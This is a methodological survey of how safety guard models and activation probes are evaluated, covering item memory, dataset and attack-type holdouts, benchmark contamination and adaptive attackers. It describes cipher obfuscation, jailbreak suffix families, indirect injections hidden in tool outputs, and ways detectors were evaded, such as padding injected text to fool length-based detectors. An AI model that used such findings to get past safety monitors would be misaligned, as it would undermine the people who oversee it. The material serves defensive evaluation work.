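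The floor eliminated the study's most striking result. Llama Guard 3 had appeared to represent 77% of the harmful requests under one cipher, yet it blocked none of them. Three transformations gave similar results for WildGuard, at 76%, 69% and 66%. The base models could decode none of the four. The probe's false positives inflate such results most when a guard blocks nothing, because every request wrongly marked as represented then counts as represented but not blocked. Zhang and colleagues warn that this pattern, with many requests represented and none blocked, is also the one that looks most publishable.

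The item-level holdout is the split-half transfer test described in the previous section, with the floors recomputed on the same kind of splits. It removed one surface change for Llama Guard 3, where the AUROC of 0.706 was just below the floor of 0.707. A gap of 0.001 means little by itself, and 95% of the splits gave AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.79. But the average was also below that of the undecodable cipher from the first analysis, so the researchers reclassified this surface change as "unmeasured".

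Zhang and colleagues also checked the guards' verdicts, rather than the probe, by putting the line naming each transformation in front of plain benign requests. With one surface change, WildGuard flagged 44 of 100 such requests but only 25 of the 100 harmful requests that were actually transformed, so they dropped this case. That left the same two surface changes and a change of word order for each guard. They treat the word-order change as a control because it leaves every word intact.

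### How much the probe remembered

For one of the surface changes, the probe on Llama Guard 3's activations had an AUROC of 0.985 when it was trained on all 200 plain requests. On new requests, its average over 200 random splits was 0.845. A probe at the same layer and position scored 0.935 on new requests in plain text, so the original 0.985 was higher than the score on new requests even without obfuscation. Zhang and colleagues now treat this as a sign that a probe is recognising items from its training set. The transformation lowered the AUROC on new requests by about 0.09, so the guard's activations still contained much of the content.

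Item memory (the gap in AUROC between familiar and new requests) was 0.147 to 0.239 for transformations that the base model could decode. That is large enough to explain the entire fall from 0.985 to 0.845 (a difference of 0.140).

Two details of the design could bias these figures in opposite directions. The researchers shuffled the harmful and benign requests independently, which separated some matched pairs and may exaggerate item memory. They also seem to have chosen the layer and position using all 200 requests, which would make the AUROC on new requests slightly too high.

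### Why the controls could not reveal the leak

A probe can recognise a transformed request only if its activations resemble those of the plain version. They often do when the model can decode the text. When it can't, training the probe on the plain version doesn't help it recognise the transformed one, so poor performance doesn't show whether the probe was trained on the plain version.

Item memory on the undecodable transformations was therefore between −0.011 and 0.017. Recomputing the floors on split items changed them by only 0.003 for one guard and 0.020 for the other, while the AUROCs of the transformations under study fell by 0.04 to 0.20. The floor was a sound check on other irrelevant features, but Zhang and colleagues had estimated it on the transformations where item memory was weakest.

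They modelled the floor on the control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which do measure memory. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in a vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising words. A linear probe reached 71.2% accuracy on this task, compared with 97.2% on the real task of identifying parts of speech. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.8% on the control task and 97.3% on the real one. Linear probes therefore memorise less than more complex ones, but they still memorise a great deal.

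The control suggested earlier for Gate applies the same idea to prompts by giving all forms of a request one random label. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to whole sentences than to words, which recur throughout a text. Transformed copies solve that problem here because each request appears more than once.

Control tasks matter less when the item split is clean. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, omits them partly because no test word appears in the training data, so the probe can't have memorised the test words' labels. The same argument applies to requests if no request in the test set has a near copy in the training set.

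### From 17 to 8, and from 23 to 7

The holdout also changed the count that most interested Zhang and colleagues, the number of harmful requests that a guard represented but didn't block. The figures below are per 100 harmful requests, and the range covers the middle 95% of the 200 splits.

| Guard | Transformation | Blocked | Represented but not blocked, probe saw the requests | Represented but not blocked, new requests | Range across splits |
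|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Surface change A | 92 | 7 | 3.3 | 0–8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Surface change B | 83 | 17 | 8.1 | 2–16 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Word order (control) | 65 | 8 | 5.0 | 0–14 |
| WildGuard | Surface change A | 75 | 23 | 4.1 | 0–10 |
| WildGuard | Surface change B | 71 | 23 | 6.8 | 2–14 |
| WildGuard | Word order (control) | 73 | 9 | 2.7 | 0–8 |

Llama Guard 3 passed 17 harmful requests under surface change B, and the original probe marked all 17 as represented. On new requests, the count was about half that. Item memory accounts for 97% to 123% of the six reductions. The share can exceed 100% because fitting on fewer requests slightly raised most of the counts. The range excludes zero only for surface change B, for both guards, so Zhang and colleagues base their main finding on that change.

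The study treats the held-out counts as lower bounds. Suppose a guard passes 20 harmful requests and has represented the content of 10 of them. A probe that can no longer recognise requests might detect that content in only 70% of the cases where it is present, and would then count 7 instead of 10. A clearly positive count can therefore still support the claim that the guard passes some harmful requests whose content it has represented.

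A count that depends on negative probe readings errs in the other direction, because the probe's misses inflate it. Suppose the guard blocks the other 80 requests and has represented all of them. The same probe misses 30% of them, which gives a count of 24 requests blocked without being represented, when the true number is zero. The count is therefore an upper bound, so a small one would be good evidence that such cases are rare, but a large one would show almost nothing.

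The lower bound allows for content that the probe misses, but not for false positives. The threshold is set so that a quarter of the benign requests score above it. If the 29 harmful requests that WildGuard passed under surface change B had scored like benign ones, about 7 would have counted as represented, and the held-out count is 6.8. For Llama Guard 3, the same calculation gives about 4 out of 17, compared with a count of 8.1 and a range of 2 to 16. The counts are therefore weak evidence that the guards pass requests they have represented, and for WildGuard they are hardly any evidence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this count is the one most vulnerable to probe errors.

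The AUROCs are better evidence that the guards represent harmful content in general. On new requests under surface change B, they were 0.767 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.772 for WildGuard, compared with floors of 0.707 and 0.661. But much of that signal may come from requests that the guards also blocked.

### The count that they did not re-read

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the guards simply flag anything that looks encoded. If so, many requests would be blocked without being represented. In 36 of the 38 combinations of guard and transformation, they found at most 1 such request per 100. The other two had 8 and 5 per 100, both for Llama Guard 3 under surface changes where the probe was too unreliable for these figures to be interpreted.

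The near-zero counts come from the original probe, which had seen every request, a leak that tends to make the count too small. They also use a lower threshold, the median benign score. At the 75th percentile of benign scores, removing item memory raised the count from at most 4 to between 7 and 26. The researchers have not repeated the split-item test at the median.

The verdicts give firmer evidence and don't require a probe. In 28 of the 38 combinations, the guard blocked none of the 100 harmful requests. A guard that reacted to encoding itself would have blocked many of them.

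### What happened to the guards' own block rates

The holdout did not change the guards' block rates, because Zhang and colleagues fitted nothing to produce the guards' verdicts. Under surface change B, Llama Guard 3 blocks 83 of the 100 harmful requests and WildGuard blocks 71, regardless of how the requests are split. The inflated figures came from the probe that the researchers fitted.

The block rates alone show large differences between transformations. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful requests under any of the twelve ciphers and character codes. Under one surface change, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 and WildGuard blocked none. The probe's activations under that change failed the screens for both guards, so the study can't show whether the guards represented the content differently or only acted on it differently.

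Length can affect verdicts as well as probes, so Zhang and colleagues calculated the largest difference between harmful and benign block rates that a rule based only on length could produce if it flagged the same number of prompts as the guard. In all six cases in the table, the guard's actual difference was larger by 10 to 32 percentage points.

### Limits of the study

The results cover two guards and one set of English requests, and the margins are thin. On new requests, the surviving AUROCs exceed their floors by 0.052 to 0.139, so another error as large as item memory could remove some of them. The floors also depend on the researchers' choice to add two standard deviations. For Llama Guard 3, the conclusions stay the same for any multiplier from 2.11 to 3.44, a range that excludes the 2.0 they used. At 2.0, one undecodable control transformation clears the floor and is ruled out only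 because the researchers exclude controls in advance. For WildGuard, the stable range is 1.58 to 2.12.

Because a linear probe can miss content, Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the guards failed to recover the meaning of the ciphers. They also haven't tested whether the verdict depends on the content that the probe finds. As a next experiment, they propose removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the verdict changes.

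A probe can also respond to features that merely accompany harm. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether probes on three families of language models could distinguish harmful requests from benign ones with a similar surface form. The probes' AUROCs were 0.996 to 0.999 on the original contrast between prompt sources, even with fully separate data, but only 0.590 to 0.690 on the full set of matched pairs. The test by Zhang and colleagues is harder than one with unrelated benign prompts because JailbreakBench matches its pairs by topic. But they have not tried their method on harmful requests that closely resemble benign ones, which they consider the sharpest remaining test of the probe.

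## Holding out whole datasets and attack types

Even after a split by item, both halves come from the same datasets. Prompts in one dataset tend to share formatting, length, topics and phrasing, and a classifier that has learned these shared features will do well on other prompts from that dataset. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage by training the classifier on all the datasets but one, scoring it on the one left out, and repeating this for every dataset.

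### How the source predicts the label

Many public collections contain only harmful or only benign prompts. If an evaluator merges several of them, anything that identifies the collection also identifies the label. A classifier could learn that text formatted like an office email is benign because most emails in the training data came from one benign collection.

Fomin merged 18 public datasets into a benchmark of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password. For the leave-one-out tests, Fomin combined two very similar datasets, which left 17 in total. Six are entirely malicious, five entirely benign and six mixed.

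A prompt's source dataset alone strongly predicts whether the prompt is malicious. Based on the published counts, a classifier that scored each prompt only by the share of malicious prompts in its source dataset would have an AUROC of about 0.97.

A linear classifier using Llama-3.1-8B's activations correctly identified which of 18 datasets a prompt came from 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a model that re-expresses activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

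### What Fomin found by leaving datasets out

Fomin fitted linear probes to the activations of four language models and compared ordinary five-fold cross-validation with leave-one-dataset-out testing.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
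| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two AUROCs in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points, so one of the three figures there must be slightly off.

Six of the datasets have official test sets, but these did not reveal the problem because they come from the same sources as the training data. The Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on them. Its accuracy on each dataset shows that the loss was uneven.

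| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, official test split | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies for a dataset come from different samples, and deepset has only 116 official test prompts, so its gap could easily be due to chance. The shortcut is easiest to learn from one-sided datasets, but the largest gap is in a dataset that is half malicious and half benign, so mixed datasets evidently also contain patterns specific to them that help a probe.

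The average does not reliably predict how well a probe will do on a particular dataset. When each dataset was held out, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 90.8% of the requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool outputs, it detected 98.9%, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

Seventeen datasets are also a small sample of sources. Fomin treats the 105,000 prompts as the sample when giving a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the Llama probe's AUROC. The probe's accuracy, averaged over the 17 left-out datasets, is 80.6%. If the datasets were a random sample of sources, that average would have a standard error of about 4 points and an interval from roughly 72% to 89%.

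### Whether the gap is a change of source

Part of the gap could also come from the classifier memorizing individual prompts, if the cross-validation folds shared near copies. Fomin searched for copies across datasets and found that 10.5% of prompts had exact duplicates, all of them benign prompts shared between benign datasets. These duplicates can't explain the gap, because their copies stay in the training data when one dataset is left out, which raises the leave-one-out score and makes the gap smaller.

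Copies within a dataset have the opposite effect. Fomin doesn't report how many there are, but there are probably some. One dataset, BIPIA, contains 15,000 prompts made by inserting attack instructions into emails, tables and code, so the same instruction may well appear in many of them.

The size of the training data is better evidence against item memory. In cross-validation, each Llama probe had about 84,000 training prompts, or about 20 per weight, the reverse of the ratio for Zhang and colleagues' probe. Fomin's probes therefore had little capacity to memorise single prompts, although they could still learn an instruction that recurs hundreds of times. The gap probably comes mostly from the change of source. Comparing leave-one-dataset-out scores with a grouped split inside each dataset would show how much of it comes from memorisation.

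Some of the gap may come from how Fomin computed the AUROC. AUROC can't be computed on a dataset with only one label, so Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 leave-one-out probes. Pooling compares a malicious prompt scored by one probe with a benign prompt scored by another, and one probe may give higher scores to all prompts. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) warns that pooling across folds can bias AUROC strongly downwards. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024), pooled scores gave AUROCs below 0.5 even on random data. Leaving out examples of one class increases the other class's share of the training data, which shifts the scores of the left-out examples towards that other class. Fomin weighted the two classes equally in training, which should remove most of this effect.

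The probes did differ in their scales, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. For probes on sparse-autoencoder features, the pooled AUROC was 0.838, while the average over the six mixed datasets, each scored by a single probe, was 0.867. The settings differed slightly, but this suggests that pooling lowers AUROC by a few points and that much of the gap would remain without it. An evaluator can avoid the problem by holding out one malicious and one benign dataset at a time, so that the same probe scores both.

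Fomin's choice of layers probably makes the gap look smaller. In the comparison of the four models, Fomin says that each model's layer and token position were chosen for the highest accuracy on left-out datasets, which is tuning on the reported result. On Llama, accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across the seven combinations tried. This tuning did not raise the Llama figure, because Fomin kept the final layer as a default even though another layer scored half a point higher. For the other three models, choosing the layer by leaving out datasets within the training data would have kept tuning separate from the final test.

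### Repairs that did not work

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including weighting datasets equally and training against a second classifier that predicted the source. The remedies changed the leave-one-out results by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The most informative was removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets. This lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on a set of injected emails and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Information about the source therefore seems to overlap with information about harm, so removing one damages the other.

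A classifier may also transfer by vocabulary alone. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested a probe for rule-breaking and unsafe text on eleven datasets, leaving out one at a time. Its mean AUROC was 0.849 when they calibrated it on the dataset being tested and 0.728 when they left that dataset out. A model that only weighed which words occurred also averaged 0.728. The probe was much better than this model on one set of regulatory cases, but much worse on a set of legal questions.

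### Leaving out attack types

Leave-one-category-out testing removes every dataset of one kind from training. When Fomin did this with the Llama probe, average accuracy fell by another 2.6 points. Most of the drop came from direct harmful requests, where accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. AdvBench and HarmBench produce similar activations, so leaving out only one of them lets the probe learn from the other. Accuracy fell by about one point or less for jailbreaks and indirect injections, which suggests that other datasets of the same kind had hardly helped the probe.

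Sadhu and colleagues saw a larger loss. When they left out all the safety datasets or all the regulatory ones, the probe's AUROC on the missing group was 0.55 in one case and 0.48 in the other, both about chance.

Narrower attack types can be just as hard to detect. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, fitted a linear probe to benign prompts and plain harmful ones, then tested it on twelve unseen families of jailbreaks. Its mean AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.95 across language models. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of real users' benign prompts, it detected 40% to 71% of the attacks on average. At a threshold meant to flag 1%, it detected only 19% to 42%. A probe can therefore have a good AUROC on an unseen family but detect its attacks poorly at a usable threshold.

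One family of attacks adds a suffix to the request, and the probe on Llama-3 detected none of its prompts at either threshold. All the published prompts in that family contain the same request, so that request might have caused the failure. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with 850 prompts of the same form, each containing a different request. They ran another detector, MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of a bank of reference prompts. On Llama-3, MTK detected 0.7% of the prompts with the suffix and 96.9% without it, so the form of the attack caused the failure.

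They then replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts in the suffix form, none of which were in the test. On Llama-3, detection of the published family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. An evaluator who had included these prompts in the reference bank would have reported a perfect score for a family that MTK otherwise almost always misses.

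New attack families are not always harder to stop. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested four families of attacks that extract a system's hidden instructions, leaving each out of training in turn. The detector caught 99.98% of the left-out attacks on average, with no false positives. However, the benign prompts for training and testing came from the same pool, so a detector could do well by flagging anything unlike that pool. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts a model's attention to make it refuse attacks, rather than a separate classifier. The defence blocked 96.4% of attacks after training on plain harmful requests alone, and 96.6% after training on three attack families.

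A small test may not show whether a classifier does worse on new attack types. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict which jailbreaks would succeed. Its AUROC was 0.930 on new requests and 0.875 when the type of rewrite was also new. The second figure has a 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.94, and only 27 of the 100 attacks had succeeded, so the drop may be due to chance. In a separate test of how well harm scores transfer, Luo and colleagues applied every rewrite to benign prompts as well as harmful ones. If only the harmful prompts are disguised, a classifier can flag the disguise instead of the harm, and holding out datasets doesn't prevent this.

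### Unseen tools and a new benchmark for agents

The same tests have exposed failures in detectors of hijacked agents. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email client, and an indirect injection in a tool's output can hijack it. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls afterwards. They trained the detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic records from five domains, including banking and medicine.

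Performance dropped little on new tasks, because the agents still used familiar tools. The researchers then hid a growing share of the tool names at test time. The AUROC of a neural network that read the sequence of tools fell from 0.936 to 0.674 once every name was hidden. A simpler model that ignored tool names stayed at 0.830 throughout. An evaluator relying on the ordinary test would therefore have picked the detector that did worse when most tools were new. The network's training data contained no hidden names, so it responded to them arbitrarily. Randomly hiding names during training raised its AUROC to 0.794 when every name was hidden at test time, without lowering it on the ordinary test.

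The detectors trained on AgentDrift did worse on another benchmark, AgentDojo, a collection of recorded agent runs, where their AUROCs were 0.47 to 0.52. When Abbasi and colleagues trained the same kinds of detector on other tasks within AgentDojo, the AUROCs were 0.74 to 0.996. Without this control, the low scores could have meant that AgentDojo was too hard for any detector to learn.

The detector that scored 0.996 relied on the words in the record. Five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of AgentDojo's hijacked runs and in none of its benign ones, so the detector could recognise the benchmark's wording without learning how a hijacked agent behaves. An instructed language model trained on neither benchmark had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. The two benchmarks differ in tools, tasks, attacks and the definition of a successful hijack, so the experiment can't show which difference made the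 trained detectors fail.

### What each holdout supports

| Held out | What is new in the report set | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Random variation in the verdicts | The classifier's verdicts on these prompts are stable |
| Prompt | The wording, but often not the request | It handles other wordings of requests it was tuned on |
| Item | The request | It handles new requests from the same sources in familiar forms |
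| Rewrite type | The way of disguising a request | It handles a disguise it was not tuned on |
| Dataset | The source, with its style and labelling rules | It handles prompts from a source it was not tuned on |
| Attack type | A whole category, such as indirect injection | It handles a kind of attack it was not tuned on |

Using a holdout lower in the table doesn't automatically apply the ones above it. A left-out dataset may share requests or rewrite templates with the training data, and an evaluator has to remove these separately. Fomin's benign datasets, for example, share prompts. The two-way design described earlier removes both shared requests and shared types of rewrite.

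An evaluator can also split by date, which is closer to deployment conditions. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023 for this purpose. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) instead monitor a stream of attack prompts for signs that none of the known methods produced them. Their two monitors detected 46% and 65% of unseen sources.

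### Why none of these tests measures an adaptive attacker

Every holdout in the table estimates an average over prompts that someone wrote without reacting to the classifier. An adaptive attacker revises each prompt after seeing whether it gets through, and needs only one success. Suppose a classifier flags 99% of the prompts in an unseen family and its misses are independent. An attacker who tries 100 different rewrites of one request has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, even if the classifier is deterministic. If the misses cluster on a few requests, the chance is lower for most other requests, but an attacker who learns from each verdict can do better than random attempts.

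Attackers can also change features that stay fixed in every static test. Several of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained relied on the length of tool outputs, and attackers write part of those outputs. Adding 1,200 characters to the injected text lowered one detector's detection rate from 77% to 3% and another's from 68% to 0%. The researchers did not check whether the longer injections would still hijack an agent. Only one of the eleven earlier evaluations they reviewed included adaptive attackers.

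Fomin says that leave-one-dataset-out testing does not measure robustness to adaptive attackers, and cites Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks. When a test includes an active attacker, the result also depends on which attacker it uses. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a genetic search, which repeatedly varies prompts and keeps the most promising ones, got past a guard in 3% of attempts. An attack driven by a language model succeeded in 19%, although it typically tried 24 candidate prompts per target, compared with 720 for the genetic search.

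## When the developer trained on the benchmark

Evaluators can leave a dataset out of training only if they train the classifier themselves. The developer of a published classifier may already have trained it on benchmark prompts or near copies of them. This overlap can raise the classifier's score, and evaluators can rarely tell by how much from its outputs alone.

### How test prompts get into training data

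Sometimes a developer adds a benchmark to the training data. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe a Polish classifier for five kinds of harmful text, trained on 26,248 public and synthetic examples. Two of their sources were test sets from PL-Guard, a Polish safety benchmark with careful human labels. Those labels made PL-Guard as attractive for training as for testing, and the developers noticed the overlap only when they checked for it.

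Test prompts can also enter the training data indirectly. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a small guard for Russian and English partly on the repository behind one of their own prompt-injection tests, and turned some of its prompts into obfuscated training examples. Their data also contained exact copies of jailbreak texts that the benchmark S-Eval wraps around its requests. They flag a similar problem in a guard from NVIDIA, whose training data comes partly from the safety dataset Aegis-2.0 and overlaps that dataset's test prompts. Of the fifteen guards they compare, NVIDIA's has the highest F1 on those prompts, 0.87, although four others reach 0.86.

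An outside evaluator cannot remove this overlap by splitting the benchmark. Suppose a guard detects 80% of new harmful requests, but its developer trained it on the 45 JailbreakBench requests that came from earlier collections, and it flags all 45. It also flags about 44 of the other 55, so its detection rate on the benchmark is 89%. A random half of the benchmark contains, on average, half of the requests used in training, so the average detection rate over many random halves is also 89%.

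### Searching the training data

Anyone with access to the training data can look for the overlap directly:

1. Convert the test prompts and training texts to a common format, such as lower case with single spaces.
2. Search for exact copies, then for near copies, for example by computing the share of a test prompt's short word sequences that occur in a training text. Unlike Jaccard similarity, this share stays high when a short prompt sits inside a long text.
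3. Plant some test prompts in the training data, both whole and shortened, to check that the search finds them.
4. Remove the matched prompts from the test and score the guard on the rest.

The detection rate then changes by a predictable amount:

rate on all prompts − rate on unmatched prompts = share matched × (rate on matched − rate on unmatched)

In the JailbreakBench example, the change is 0.45 × (100 − 80), or 9 points. If the developer had trained on only 5 of the 100 requests, the same 20-point difference would change the rate by 1 point. A small change after removing the matching prompts can therefore mean that few prompts matched, even if the guard does much better on those prompts.

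*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports a search of a guard's training data for word sequences from two agent benchmarks. Short sequences overlapped because they consisted of common words, but no sequence of ten or more words did. A search for sequences of at least ten words finds long verbatim copies but misses paraphrases and shorter copied prompts.

Górski and colleagues converted all text to lower case, collapsed the spaces, and searched their training pool for exact copies of PL-Guard's test rows. They found 899 of the 900 rows in the ordinary test set and 765 of the 900 in the adversarial version. Their classifier had reached an F1 of 0.997 for detecting unsafe text on PL-Guard, with a false-positive rate of 1.0%, and did no worse on the adversarial version. They attribute these scores to memorisation and exclude both sets from their results. Rescoring the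 other 135 adversarial rows would not have helped much, because these are probably altered versions of ordinary rows that were in the pool.

Two other benchmarks overlapped less. Górski and colleagues dropped 149 of the 1,000 rows of KLEJ CBD, a cyberbullying test, and 461 of the 24,000 rows of BAN-PL, a collection of social media posts. F1 was between 0.56 and 0.67 on the remaining rows and on a third benchmark that had no exact matches. These scores are far below 0.997, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the whole difference to memorization. In BAN-PL, for example, the posts that count as harmless are full of profanity, and the classifier flagged 85.5% of them.

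They also searched the training data for the 520 prompts of Gadzi Język, the benchmark used for their main results, and found no copies. But they had chosen their best model by its score on those prompts, and searching the training data cannot detect that kind of tuning.

Oblakov and colleagues searched for near copies as well as exact ones. When they tested the search on planted prompts, it found every whole copy, and copies shortened by a fifth still shared at least 70% of their word sequences with the original. The table shows the four test sets where they found the most overlap.

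| Test set | Share of prompts matched | Measure | Change after removing matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 | 0.8229 to 0.8230 without exact matches; 0.809 at the strictest cut |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | Detection rate | 0.806 to 0.784 |
| Russian prompt injections | at least 27.1% | Detection rate | Less than 0.001 |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 | 0.017 |

F1 changed by less than 0.017 on the other rescored benchmarks. For Aegis-2.0, the first removal took out 199 exact matches, 176 of them with substantive content, and F1 stayed the same. The guard therefore seems to have done no better on prompts it had been trained on than on the rest, possibly because it was trained for only two passes over 464,092 examples, while the leading versions of Baszta were trained for ten passes over a much smaller pool.

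The change on S-Eval is harder to interpret because all the matches there belong to one category of jailbreaks. The guard detects 99.6% of the attacks in that category and 78.4% of the others. The guard may have memorised the jailbreak texts in that category, or the category may be easy for any guard. Testing a guard that was not trained on those texts would help to separate the two explanations.

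The result for Russian prompt injections provides almost no evidence about memorization. The guard missed only 4 of 4,417 attacks, so removing prompts could not change its detection rate by much. Oblakov and colleagues therefore do not treat the 99.9% detection rate as an independent estimate of performance on new attacks.

Near-copy matching has the same weaknesses here as when an evaluator splits prompts. Oblakov and colleagues' search could not detect translated or obfuscated copies. Loose matching also deletes too much. One of the team's early rules, based on four-character sequences, would have removed 92% to 96% of the candidate training data, and a later one discarded too many harmless examples paired with harmful ones. For most of the data, they settled on removing only exact copies of at least 40 characters. Aegis-2.0 was on their list of tests to protect, but a fifth of its prompts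 still matched the training data.

Even when a search finds every copy, the prompts that remain after the copies are removed may come from a source the guard was trained on. The guard's familiarity with that source can still raise its score, an effect Fomin removed by leaving out whole datasets.

A developer can go further and retrain without the overlapping texts. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares ways to select text for training language models, and removes overlap from both the test and the training data. Removing 163 matched test questions changed the measured advantage of one method by at most 0.05 points. For a guard, the strongest version of this test would be to train one copy with the benchmark and one without, then score both on the same prompts. The prompts would be equally difficult for both copies, so the average difference over several training runs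 would show how much the overlap had added to the score.

Outsiders usually cannot check a guard's training data for test prompts unless the data is public, as WildGuard's is. Górski and colleagues compared Baszta with guards from other developers, including Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, but could search only their own training data. They could verify that the remaining test rows had no exact copy in Baszta's training data, but had to assume this was also true for the other guards.

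### Comparing public prompts with new ones

An evaluator who cannot see the training data can write new prompts, keep them unpublished and compare the guard's score on them with its score on a public benchmark. If nobody published the prompts before the guard's release, its developer cannot have copied them from a public source. The score on the new prompts is useful on its own, but a lower score than on the benchmark does not prove that the developer trained on the benchmark, because the new prompts may be harder.

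*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points, scoring 56.2% on the public prompts and 49.7% on the new ones. Young suggests that developers may have trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the gaps do not prove this and did not search any training data.

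About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are benign, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that passed every prompt would therefore classify 38% of the public prompts correctly and 7% of the new ones, a gap of 32 points without any memorization.

The last column of the table gives each guard's estimated gap on harmful prompts alone, based on the published totals. The estimate is a range because the accuracy on the ten new benign prompts is unknown. The calculation uses Young's totals of 935 harmful and 510 benign prompts because the counts in the list of sources add up to 100 prompts too many.

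| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts | Reported gap, in points | Estimated gap on harmful prompts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

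The share of benign prompts explains most or all of the gap for ShieldGemma-9B and Llama Guard 3. Qwen3Guard-8B's gap must have another cause, but it may not be that the prompts are new, because they also differ from the old ones in other ways.

Many of the public prompts state a harmful aim openly. Young wrote most of the new ones to sound professional or otherwise plausible, for example as research or as a supplier's query about database access. One example includes a question that many people would consider harmless, about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. Young reports that annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard with a different policy could reasonably pass some of these prompts. Young also notes that the new prompts may favour styles of attack that their author expected to succeed.

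Some public prompts were difficult too, so publication alone evidently did not make a prompt easy. At least seven of the ten guards failed on 291 prompts, and at least 146 of these were public, because only 145 prompts were new. Across all the guards, the error rate was 57% on jailbreaks collected from the internet in 2022 and 2023, but 9% to 28% on the JailbreakBench categories.

Harder test items can cause a large drop in accuracy without any memorisation. Recht and colleagues gave this explanation for the 11 to 14 points that image classifiers lost on their new ImageNet test set, even though they had followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Young did not try to match the new prompts to the old ones, so difficulty could explain even a much larger drop. The ranking of the guards also changed almost completely, unlike that of the ImageNet models, but this too is weak evidence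 of memorisation. The two guards with the best accuracy on the new prompts, Llama Guard 3 1B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, misclassified over a third of all benign prompts, and flagging harmless requests lowers accuracy only slightly in a set that is 93% harmful.

The small gap also does not show that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B generalises well. The model correctly flagged 49.9% of all harmful prompts and passed 12.5%. For the other 37.6%, the evaluation software probably could not read the model's output as a verdict. Young found that the model sometimes answered a request instead of labelling it.

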